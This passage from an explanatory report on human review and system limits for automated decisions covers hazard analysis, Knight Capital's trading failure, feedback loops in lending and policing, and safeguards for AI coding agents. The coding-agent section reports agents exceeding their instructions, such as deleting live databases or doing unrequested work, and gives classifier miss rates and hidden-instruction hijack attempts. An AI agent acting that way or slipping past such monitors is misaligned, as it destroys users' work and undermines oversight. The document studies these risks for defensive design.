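The reviewer is also a component of the system and can take unsafe actions. Failing to hold a decision that should be held is a missed error, and holding one wrongly is a false override. The formula for errors after review already covers both. The last two rows describe reviewers who judge a case correctly but still cause harm, which neither the detection rate nor the false override rate measures. HMRC's decision to suspend Child Benefit before the payroll check is an example of wrong order, in the third row.

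Analysts may not remove an unsafe action from the list just because a later safeguard exists. A wrongful suspension by the software stays on the list even though a reviewer might catch it, because in the worst case the reviewer won't.

In the fourth step, analysts work backwards from each unsafe action to the scenarios that could produce it. They examine the controller's rules, its process model and the feedback it receives. They also consider cases in which the controller gives the right command and something goes wrong afterwards. Each scenario can then supply a design requirement:

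| How the payment could stop wrongly | Requirement |
|---|---|
| The record gives an amount but no dates | Every wage record carries the dates it covers |
| The software treats the lack of a new report as proof that wages haven't changed | The software asks for confirmation before it suspends on a record that ended more than 14 days ago |
| The reviewer's screen shows the same £1,600 and nothing else | The screen shows the record's dates and whatever the claimant has reported since |
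| The reviewer assumes that the software checks dates, and its designers assumed that the reviewer would | The office makes one of them responsible and tells both teams |
| A hold needs a written justification, while letting a suspension through takes one click | A hold takes no more effort than a release |
| The reviewer places a hold after the payment run has closed | The payment system confirms each hold, and the office can pay the same day |

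A tester can check most of these directly, for instance by giving the software a record from last year. It is much harder to test whether reviewers have followed an instruction to be more careful.

Leveson and Thomas give an example of why such instructions often fail to address the real problem. Pilots kept breaking the rudder pedals in an Austrian flight simulator, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator didn't, so pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to. The university could have trained the pilots or bought stronger pedals, but the better solution was to add the missing movement. Much like those pilots, a reviewer who sees an undated wage lacks information that the system should provide.

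### The order of remedies

Safety engineers conventionally try first to remove a hazard, then to make it less likely, then to contain it when it occurs, and finally to limit the damage.

If legislators agreed, the benefits office could remove the hazard by awarding the benefit for a fixed three months, based on income at the time of the claim. No later wage record could then stop a payment during those months. The 14-day rule only makes the hazard less likely, since a record can be recent and still wrong. The office could contain a wrongful suspension by restoring the payment before the claimant's rent is due, and it could contain a fault that affected many people at once by capping daily suspensions. Emergency loans and back pay would limit the damage.

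Human approval only makes the hazard less likely, so it ranks below any change that removes it. In most cases it also ranks below the 14-day rule, because software applies the rule every time, whereas approval depends on someone noticing the problem in each file. If reviewers see a case only after the suspension has begun, they can at best contain the hazard. An appeal that succeeds weeks later limits the damage.

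A remedy near the top of the order can make approval counterproductive. Suppose the office's software proposes 5,000 suspensions a year and 400 of them (8%) are wrong. Reviewers with a detection rate of 50% and a false override rate of 3% would miss 200 wrong suspensions and block 138 justified ones, reducing errors from 400 to 338. If the 14-day rule prevents 300 of the 400 wrong suspensions, the same reviewers would increase errors from 100 to 188, because they would catch only 50 wrong suspensions and still block 138 justified ones.

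Approval would then be worth keeping only if wrongly suspending a benefit did more than 2.76 times as much harm as blocking a justified suspension. That may well be true when the first error leaves somebody without money for rent and the second costs the office a month's benefit. But managers who add a design fix should recalculate whether the existing human check still helps.

The order is a guide to where to look first, but it can mislead anyone who applies it mechanically. The office could prevent every wrongful suspension by never suspending anyone, but that would cost a lot of public money. A reviewer who telephones each claimant may also prevent more harm than a badly written date rule. Still, people who begin with approval often stop there, because a reviewer is easy to add and requires no change to the law or the software.

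### A welfare tool in a Dutch city

De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) at Delft University of Technology carried out a similar analysis of a real system in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*. They studied Avola, which helps caseworkers in an unnamed Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare by applying rules that its developers derived from legislation. The city describes Avola in a public algorithm register, where residents can look up the software it uses. The register covers 18 systems in use, and the researchers analysed only Avola's entry.

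The researchers interviewed four municipal staff and drew a preliminary map from the register and other documents. Six people then corrected the map in two three-hour workshops. Two worked for the city, two for civil society organisations, and two for the municipal ombudsman, who mediates between residents and the city. The researchers combined the six corrected maps and did the rest of the STPA themselves.

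The city emphasises in the register that a caseworker makes the final decision, but one of the researchers' scenarios shows how that safeguard could fail. A member of the ombudsman's staff had suggested that government records might be out of date. In the scenario, Avola uses an outdated record and wrongly advises against a claim. The caseworker accepts the advice, partly because a program that simply applies the law seems unlikely to be wrong, and an eligible resident receives nothing. De Troya and colleagues don't report that this has happened.

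A legal adviser from one of the civil society organisations pointed out that the register does not describe the conditions in which caseworkers decide. Caseworkers may be short of time, and quality assurance staff check whether their departures from Avola's advice were justified. If nobody checks decisions that follow the advice, caseworkers have a good reason to agree with it. The Bellmon Review put similar pressure on Social Security judges when it singled out those who often awarded benefits.

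In another scenario, the resident's complaint goes back to the caseworker responsible. In the city's assessment of Avola's effect on fundamental rights, officials had to say which error measures they used. They answered that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached". If staff also handle complaints one at a time, they may never notice that many residents have the same problem, and nobody will ask the developer to correct the rule. De Troya and colleagues found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights, but they had no error rate to examine.

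The ombudsman's staff had doubts about the exercise and added least to the maps. One observed that the line between resident and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the page. The researchers accept that a map cannot show the human side. However, someone from the ombudsman's office thought of outdated records, which suggests that analysts should invite people who deal with complaints even if they dislike diagrams.

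The researchers say that the register alone would not have revealed these hazards, but this is a weak test of the method because a register entry is only a short public description. An experienced caseworker might have listed outdated records and unread complaints in an afternoon, without a diagram. The study had only eight participants, none of them Avola's developers, so it is better evidence that people can apply STPA to a welfare system than that STPA finds hazards that other methods miss.

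### Labour and judgement

STPA takes a lot of work. If the benefits office has 10 controllers with five control actions each, the four forms give 200 entries to consider, and three scenarios for each entry would make 600 scenarios. Many entries will be empty or trivial, but someone has to check each one to find out. Thomas (2024) tells newcomers in *STPA Scenarios New Approach* that they need training and practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient.

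Companies that develop machine learning may not be ready to do this kind of hazard analysis. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning systems. They spent about five minutes each introducing STPA and an older method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), then asked participants how they might use them.

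In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the ways each part or step could fail. They score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for likelihood and for how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three scores to decide what to fix first. An outage of the benefits office's wage data might score 7 for severity, 3 for likelihood and 2 for difficulty of detection, giving a product of 42.

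Participants liked the structure of both methods, and several thought STPA was better at showing how software fits into a larger process. They also expected it to need more training and more cooperation between teams. Many worked in companies that reward teams for launching products, and one product manager said firms would have to "dramatically change the incentive structure" before engineers took on such work. These are first impressions after a very short introduction, so they are better evidence of obstacles to adoption than of whether either method works.

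The result also depends on who does the analysis. Leveson and Thomas say that their four forms of unsafe action are provably complete, but this applies only to the categories. An analyst who has never met a claimant with irregular wages may leave out the entry that matters most. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal procedure for beginners who get stuck. It should also help reviewers find gaps, but it can't supply facts about claimants' lives that neither the analysts nor the reviewers know.

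Rismani and colleagues add that neither method can determine whether a technology is good for society. Engineers could use STPA to make software that infers people's gender from photographs slightly safer without asking whether anyone should build it.

### Hazards without probabilities

STPA is a worst-case method, so it produces a list of hazards without estimating how often each will occur. Leveson and Thomas defend this by arguing that software and people don't fail at random the way worn metal does. They cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

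An office with a limited budget has to choose among 600 scenarios, and ranking them by the seriousness of the loss isn't enough when most end with someone losing a payment. It also has to consider how likely each scenario is, though an invented probability can do harm if managers use it to dismiss a hazard. The benefits office has an advantage over aircraft designers because it can count its errors. If its samples trace many of them to one faulty rule, that rule deserves attention before a scenario that has never occurred. The worst-case list is more useful for rare and severe harms, where sampling provides little information.

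### Whether it finds more than FMEA

Leveson and Thomas report that many evaluations have compared STPA with FMEA and other traditional methods. In all of them, they say, STPA found every scenario the other methods found and many more, at much lower cost. In some cases the system had already had an accident that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA identified its cause.

That last kind of test is a good one because the analysts can't work backwards from the answer. However, the people making these claims developed and teach the method, and they refer readers to presentations at their own workshops. The unbroken record of success is also a little suspicious, since analysts who choose to run such comparisons may be more skilled in STPA or more enthusiastic about it than most. Rismani and colleagues found that practitioners wanted concrete evidence of what STPA delivers before they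 would try it, and called for studies to test such methods on machine learning.

The difference between the methods may also be smaller than it looks. An FMEA of the benefits office's wage data would include an outage but could easily omit the outdated record, because the data arrived exactly as specified. An analyst who described the function as "supply the claimant's current income" would include the outdated record too. STPA makes that description more likely because analysts start from the harm to the claimant, but a good analyst could arrive at it with either method.

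The comparisons that Leveson and Thomas summarise count the scenarios found, which does not show whether STPA prevents harm. Showing that would require comparing the number of wrongful suspensions in similar offices with and without STPA. Aviation and medical devices became safer as engineers adopted formal safety methods, according to Rismani and colleagues, but regulation and company organisation also changed, and STPA is only one recent method among many.

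An analysis also does not prevent harm if the people in charge ignore it. Robodebt's averaging rule would clearly belong under "given wrongly", because it could lead to a debt notice for someone who had earned nothing in the fortnight concerned. But Australian officials did not need STPA to find this problem, because their own analysis had shown before the scheme began that averaging was inaccurate.

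## Limits built into the system

An organisation can cap the damage its software does without working out which decisions are wrong. For example, banks set a daily limit on cash machine withdrawals. The limit applies equally to a customer and to a thief who has the customer's card and PIN, so the machine doesn't have to tell them apart.

### A bound on harm

Suppose a fault is making some automated decisions wrong. Let N be the number of decisions a day that the fault can affect, T the number of days before someone detects the fault and stops it, and L the most that one wrong decision can cost. The total harm is then at most:

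N × T × L

The bound assumes that every affected decision is wrong and costs the maximum, so the real harm will usually be much smaller. But nobody needs to know the error rate to calculate it, which makes it useful for faults that haven't happened yet. Each of the common limits reduces one of the three factors:

| Limit | Example at the benefits office | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | A new rule applies to 1% of cases in its first month | N |
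| Rate cap | The software may suspend at most 40 payments a day | N |
| Automatic stop | Suspensions halt if claimants overturn a fifth of the week's total | T |
| Size cap | The software may recover at most £50 a month from a claimant | L |
| Restricted permissions | The software can suspend a payment but can't close a claim | L |
| Reversible action | Staff can restore a suspended payment the same day | L |
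| Waiting period | A suspension starts a month after the letter, so a claimant can object first | L |

The benefits office makes about 8,300 decisions a month. If it applies a faulty rule to every case and takes a month to notice, the rule affects about 8,300 people. If it first releases the rule to a random 1% of cases, the rule affects about 83. With a maximum loss of £400 per decision, the maximum total loss falls from about £3.3 million to about £33,000.

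A small release also produces less evidence. The office's usual monthly sample of 400 decisions would include about four made under the new rule, so staff should check all 83 decisions made under it, which takes about 14 hours. If the rule is wrong half the time, they will know within a week or two. If it only doubles the usual error rate from 4% to 8%, they should expect about seven errors instead of three, and a control chart has only about a 22% chance of signalling the increase. If the office then extends the rule to 10% of cases and checks all of those too, the chance of a signal in the second month is about 98%. By then the rule will have caused about 37 additional errors, compared with about 330 in the first month of a full release.

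Unlike HMRC's Child Benefit pilot, the first stage has to use the same process as the full release.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in August 2012 because of a fault that lasted 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, described the fault in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

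Knight's software split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Until 2003 it used a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when the order was complete. Knight left Power Peg on its servers after that. In 2005 engineers moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. In 2012 Knight's engineers wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the switch that had turned on Power Peg. They meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, but a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked.

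The exchange's programme opened on 1 August. Seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the switch started Power Peg, which no longer had its counter and so kept sending orders after the customers' orders were complete. Knight's software turned 212 small orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. The firm ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

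One of Knight's limits restricted how far an order's price could differ from the market price, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as these had. It would probably have done little anyway, because the main problem was the number of orders. Another limit capped the account where the unwanted positions built up at $2 million. At the average pace that morning, Knight's positions would have passed $2 million in about a second. But this limit wasn't connected to the software that sent orders, and the monitoring screen did not display it or raise an alarm.

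Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but stopping the trading took much longer because Knight had no automatic halt and no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system. Technicians looked for the fault while the software kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This restored an earlier version that was also unsafe, and Power Peg started on those servers as well.

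Knight had also released the new code in stages, starting on 27 July. The programme it was written for didn't open until 1 August, so the earlier stages can't have tested much. Before the market opened that day, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but these weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them.

Each wrong trade could also make the next one more expensive. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%. A cap on the firm's total position would therefore have been more reliable than any estimate of the loss on one order.

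According to the SEC, a second person checking the installation could have prevented the event. That check would have applied case-by-case approval to one software change instead of millions of orders. Organisations can usually review every change to the rules, even when there are too many decisions to review individually.

### The Market Access Rule

The SEC already required limits of this kind. Its *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced the Market Access Rule for firms that trade directly on an exchange or give customers that access. The rule, as published in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires these firms to set credit or capital thresholds in advance, for each customer and for the firm as a whole, and to reject any order that would exceed them. Firms must also reject orders with an unsuitable price or size, whether one at a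 time or "over a short period of time", and orders that look like duplicates. Only people and accounts that the firm has approved may use its trading systems.

Software can apply these limits by adding up and comparing numbers, without judging whether a trade is wise. The firm must generally control the limits itself, review them at least once a year and have its chief executive certify them. It also chooses the thresholds, since the rule requires only that they be "appropriate".

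The rule had applied for about a year when Knight failed. Knight's compliance staff had listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that the firm complied. They had not asked what would happen if the order software malfunctioned. After an earlier error cost the firm nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, Knight fixed the system involved but did not consider whether other systems could send wrong orders. The SEC (2013) fined it $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule.

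The Knight case therefore supports hard limits and shows the risk of relying on firms to build them. It doesn't show how well such limits work at other firms, because an error that a cap stops in its first second rarely becomes public.

### Permission requests from coding agents

AI coding agents write software and run commands on a developer's computer, so a mistake can delete files or expose passwords. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for permission before it changed a file or ran a command. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests, and a later announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives a figure of 97%. Most of the commands were probably harmless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they seem to take more care over some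 decisions than others.

Anthropic tested this more directly. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request contained a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

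The classifier missed only six of the commands that testers refused. Using the testers as well as the classifier would therefore have raised the number of dangerous commands caught from 937 to 943, and 110 would still have passed both.

Anthropic was measuring its own product, and several details make the size of the gap uncertain. Testers had less reason to protect a test environment than developers have to protect their own work, although knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline over a session comes from comparing different people. The announcement also gives no false override rate for this test, which matters because a reviewer who refused every command would have caught all 1,053.

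People can do much better in easier conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. The session was short, the descriptions were in plain language, and participants should have refused more than a third of the actions. A developer, by contrast, may see hundreds of harmless technical commands before a dangerous one.

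Developers who carefully review the code their agents write don't necessarily check the agents' actions as closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% against 43%). This difference remained after adjusting for how much people used agents, but the survey can't explain it, and the answers are self-reported.

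Wu, Wermke and colleagues also cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions, in which experienced users both turned on automatic approval and interrupted the agent more often than other users. They seem to have let the agent work and stepped in when it went wrong instead of approving each step, which may be a sensible use of limited attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request and finds that asking about every action can be less safe than asking about fewer, though this result comes from a model, not from observing people.

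### Replacing the approver

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, allows some low-risk actions under fixed rules and sends the rest to a classifier, which is a language model. The classifier first runs a quick check that leans towards blocking. If that check flags an action, the classifier runs a longer one before allowing or blocking it.

On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5%, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. Adding the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17% on a set of real actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. That set contained only 52 actions, so the true miss rate with both stages could easily be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

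In the earlier formula, these figures correspond to a detection rate of 83% and a false override rate of 0.4%. The classifier would reduce errors if more than about one action in 200 were dangerous. Dangerous actions may be rarer than that, but a wrong block usually means the agent has to make one more attempt, while a wrong deletion may destroy weeks of the user's work.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to take over. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent taking only harmless actions would reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 actions on average, compared with about 235 if the classifier used only its first stage.

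The classifier still judges each action before it takes effect, so Anthropic has both redesigned the system and replaced the approver. The stop after repeated blocks is a limit in the stricter sense, as is a category of actions the classifier is meant never to approve. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283.

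Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting data from a company's live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm, so the difference may partly reflect who used each mode and for what. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tried to hijack agents with hidden instructions, making 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode. None succeeded, but only 0.09% succeeded with the permission checks turned off, so the models' own resistance probably explains most of the result.

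An independent test produced much worse results. In April, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on requests that were deliberately vague about how far the agent could go. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went too far. More than a third of all the actions fell outside the classifier's scope. Among the 160 actions it did judge, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones, so on these tasks it was about as likely to block an authorised action as an unauthorised one.

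Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the unusual tasks and don't consider the two results contradictory. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. But vague requests are common in ordinary work, and detection rates for clearly dangerous commands are probably a poor guide to how well the classifier handles them.

### Undoing an action

The text of a command doesn't always show what it will do, because the result can depend on other files in the project. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a system, Caper, that runs the command first in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what software can reach. Caper saves a snapshot of the sandbox beforehand and records what the command changes. A language model then compares the changes with the user's request, and Caper either keeps them or restores the snapshot.

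Of 682 tasks from an existing benchmark, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 14.8% with each of six other systems. One of the six was a version of auto mode that used a different classifier model. In a second set of tasks, where harmful behaviour was hidden inside ordinary tools, the figures were 7.8% and at least 35.3%. Caper blocked only one of 102 harmless versions of the same tasks. Other researchers need to repeat the comparison, because the developers tested their own system, ran each task once and built the second set around the weakness that Caper addresses.

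Caper can undo only what happens inside the sandbox. It can't recall data that has left, so it turns off outgoing network access and just records attempts to connect. Similarly, the benefits office can restore a payment within a day, but not a tenancy the claimant has already lost.

### What limits cost

Limits also block or delay correct decisions. Of the 5,000 suspensions a year in the earlier example, 400 were wrong. If the office gave a month's notice and all 400 of those claimants used it to prove their case, it would also pay an extra month's benefit to 4,600 people who no longer qualified. That is 11.5 months of benefit for each wrongful suspension avoided, though the office might recover some of the money. The notice could still be worthwhile if a missed payment can lead to eviction. A month's delay before new awards, however, would leave people who qualify without money.

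Someone also has to maintain the limits. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but demanding. Users must configure each new capability, and tasks that need network access break the isolation. If limits are a nuisance, people remove them. In Anthropic's August figures, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with all permission requests turned off.

People may also be reluctant to set firm limits. In a second group of Yan's participants, each person wrote four rules before the simulated day began, covering spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private data. For each, they could tell the assistant to go ahead, ask first or never act. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than the group that reviewed every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision,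 and when the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. Yan added some participants to this group after the initial random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that rules set in advance are safer no matter who writes them.

Harm that nobody foresaw when setting the limits is the hardest to estimate. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Several interviewees described agents that stayed inside their permitted workspace but did more than anyone had asked. A limit on where an agent may act doesn't prevent unwanted work within that area, just as Knight's limit on prices didn't restrict the number of orders.

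Small errors can also stay below every limit. No sensible size cap would have blocked HMRC's £2 State Pension errors. They had gone on for years, so HMRC most needed to detect them sooner.

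## Feedback from past decisions

Organisations use the results of past decisions to improve later ones. In corrective feedback, people use those results to repair the process. For example, an office may notice that tribunals keep overturning the same kind of refusal and rewrite the rule behind it. In self-reinforcing feedback, decisions shape the data that later seem to justify them. If inspectors look for fraud mainly in one district, they will find most of it there, and their records will make that district look like the right choice.

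A reviewer who reads one file may learn whether a claimant committed fraud, but can't learn from it how many similar people the office left alone or whether anyone changed a rule after the last mistake.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

A lender finds out whether an applicant would repay only if it approves the loan. It can therefore identify wrongful approvals from defaults, but it cannot tell which refusals were wrongful.

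*Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender. LendingClub issued 53,367 loans, and 8,644 of those borrowers (16%) defaulted. Nobody knows whether the other 337,277 applicants would have repaid. From these outcomes alone, the share of all applicants who would have repaid could be anywhere between 11% and 98%.

Testing a lending model on approved applicants misstates its accuracy and fairness for everyone who applies, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). In *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023) simulated a lender whose first data included no good repayers from a group that made up 15% of the population. The model refused everyone in that group, so none of them entered the data, and retraining never corrected the mistake.

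The model's score is the chance that it ranks a random repayer above a random defaulter, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On the data the lender could see, the model scored 0.811, slightly better than the 0.795 of a model that had started with representative data. On the whole population, it scored 0.660 and the other model scored 0.756. A lender that compared the two models on its own records would have chosen the worse one. In another simulation, tightening the approval standard once, at the start, excluded the group just as permanently.

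*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) constructs an extreme case in which every loan applicant would repay. Nine in ten applicants are of one type and the rest of another, and the model is so simple that it can't raise the estimated chance of repayment for one type without lowering it for the other. If the model initially favours the smaller group, the lender approves only that group, and everyone approved repays. Retraining on those repayments then further raises the predicted risk of default for the other 90%.

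Real models are more flexible than this, and new applicants can help them learn. *Reinforcement Learning in Credit Scoring and Underwriting* (2022) simulated a lender that always followed its current best estimate. The lender failed to learn from a fixed pool of applicants but could do well when new ones kept arriving. Missing outcomes probably do the most harm when the same kinds of people keep scoring below the approval cutoff.

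### Correct findings, wrong conclusion

Suppose the benefits office also carries out 1,000 fraud checks a year across two equally large groups of claimants, and 5% of each group commits fraud. In the first year, 600 of the checks are on group A and 400 on group B, perhaps because the investigators' office is in a town where most of group A lives.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Checks in the first year | 600 | 400 |
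| Frauds found | 30 | 20 |
| Frauds found per 100 checks | 5 | 5 |
| Next year's checks, if they follow finds in proportion | 600 | 400 |
| Next year's checks, if all go to the group with more finds | 1,000 | 0 |

If the office divides its checks in proportion to past finds, it will find 30 and 20 frauds again, and the 60/40 split will never correct itself. Innocent people in group A will face 50% more checks than innocent people in group B every year. If the office instead sends all its checks to the group with more finds, the split will become 100/0 in the second year, and group B will appear to have no fraud.

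Every finding of fraud is correct. Ten perfect reviewers would confirm all 50, and a tribunal would reject any appeal. The error is comparing the 30 findings in group A with the 20 in group B without dividing each by the number of checks. An analyst could spot this in the first year from the third row of the table, but once every check goes to group A, group B has no rate to compare.

### Runaway loops in policing

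Researchers worked out this mathematics for predictive policing, in which software uses crime records to decide where to send patrols. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated PredPol, a commercial system, on drug crime in Oakland, California. In the simulation, PredPol kept sending police to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved away from the estimated rate of drug use.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explained the result with an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two districts. Each day an officer draws a ball to decide where to go, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour if they find a crime. When both districts have the same crime rate, the officer doesn't learn this. The long-run share of red balls is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers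 of red and black balls. An urn that starts with 60 red and 40 black balls will most likely settle between 50% and 70% red, while one that starts with six red and four black could easily settle anywhere from 30% to 86%.

In the urn model, even a slight difference in crime rates eventually sends all patrols to one district. If one district has a crime rate of 10% and the other 11%, the second ends up with every patrol. At these rates, an office that started with an even split and divided each round's checks in proportion to the previous round's finds would give the second district 72% of its checks after 10 rounds and 92% after 25. Reallocating more often makes this happen sooner, since 25 rounds take 25 years with annual reviews but less than a month with daily ones.

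Whether this is a failure depends on the aim. Ensign and colleagues want each district to get patrols in proportion to its crime, which would mean about 52% for the second district. A manager who only wants the most finds per patrol should send every patrol to the second district, as long as the rates stay the same. But the manager would have no way to notice if crime rose in the first district.

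Crime reports from residents reduce the feedback problem because they don't depend on where police patrol. In Ensign and colleagues' simulation of two Oakland districts, the district with more crime should have received 56.7% of patrols based on the true crime rates. It received 100% when the model used only crimes that officers discovered. Giving residents' reports equal weight brought the share closer to 56.7% but didn't fully correct it, even though the simulation assumed that residents of both districts were equally likely to report crime. In practice, residents of some districts report a smaller share of crimes, which introduces another bias.

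The evidence from actual policing is older and mixed. A randomised trial published in 2018 compared days when an algorithm chose the places to patrol with days when human analysts did, and found no significant racial difference in arrests. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) notes that the trial didn't examine where police concentrate after long use of the algorithm, which could reveal a feedback loop. The National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2024) summarises a workshop at which Nancy La Vigne of the National Institute of Justice, which had funded predictive algorithms, gave her judgement, rather than a measured finding, that in practice they had fuelled over-policing.

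Semsar and colleagues ran a simulation on crime records from Baltimore. They compared predictive software with ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with many past crimes, and found feedback loops in both. Over 300 simulated days, the predictive software was more accurate and on average less biased, but its bias grew faster. In some versions, the extra officers went to White neighbourhoods. Feedback loops can therefore arise without machine learning, and they amplify whatever imbalance the records start with, which may not be the one people expect.

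### When a prediction changes the outcome

In the fraud example, checks changed the office's records but not claimants' behaviour. Decisions can also change the behaviour being predicted. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and so charges more interest, which makes default more likely.

Let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that appear once an organisation uses that model. A model with settings θₛ is performatively stable if no other model would fit D(θₛ) better:

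θₛ = arg min over θ of the average loss of θ on D(θₛ)

An organisation that retrains a stable model on fresh data gets the same model back.

Suppose 6% of a bank's borrowers would default at its lowest interest rate. The bank charges more when it predicts more risk, and each percentage point of predicted risk therefore adds 0.4 points to the real default rate. If the bank predicts 6%, then 8.4% default. If it retrains its model and predicts 8.4%, about 9.4% default. With repeated retraining, the predicted and actual rates converge on 10%, where they match.

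Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model when ε < γ/β. ε measures how far the data move when the model changes, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves around the best model. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or the model changes. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks when this ratio is below one. With squared error, the bank's ratio is 0.4. If each point of predicted risk added 1.2 points to defaults instead, predictions would climb until something else stopped them.

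Retraining can also make predictions swing back and forth. Suppose the benefits office checks everyone in a district where its model predicts fraud, and the checks deter all of it. The next model predicts no fraud there, so the office withdraws its checks and fraud returns. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, show that retraining on data collected under earlier models as well as the latest one reaches a stable model in a wider range of cases.

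A model can be stable without being good. The bank's final model is perfectly calibrated, since it predicts that 10% of borrowers will default and 10% do, but four of every ten defaults happen because of the bank's own interest rates. If the bank treated every borrower as having no risk, only 6% would default, and even its average squared error would fall from 0.09 to 0.06. Retraining would never settle on a prediction of zero, because the bank would see 6% of borrowers default and raise its estimate.

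Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss on the data that results from its own use. They show that stable and optimal models are close together when predictions have weak effects and the loss doesn't change too steeply with the data. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining converges to the model with the highest loss. "Optimal" refers only to prediction error, so a lender could predict perfectly by charging such high interest that everyone defaulted. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's review of the field, *Performative Prediction* (2023), distinguishes learning, which finds patterns that already exist, from steering, which makes people easier to predict by changing what they do.

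The same problem occurs in medicine when a model predicts that certain patients will do badly, doctors therefore treat them less aggressively, and they do badly as a result. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) proves that a model can harm a group of patients in this way and still predict well afterwards, so a control chart of its accuracy would show nothing wrong. The paper also argues that a model that is equally well calibrated before and after its introduction is useless for decisions, because using it has changed nothing.

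### Flagged payments at a real benefits office

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most working-age benefits in Britain, uses a model to flag possible fraud when new Universal Credit claimants ask for an advance on their first payment. The model learned from the outcomes of past advances, so a feedback loop is possible. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment covering the year to March 2025, staff review flagged requests mixed with a random control group, without knowing which is which. The model found fraud about three times as effectively as random selection.

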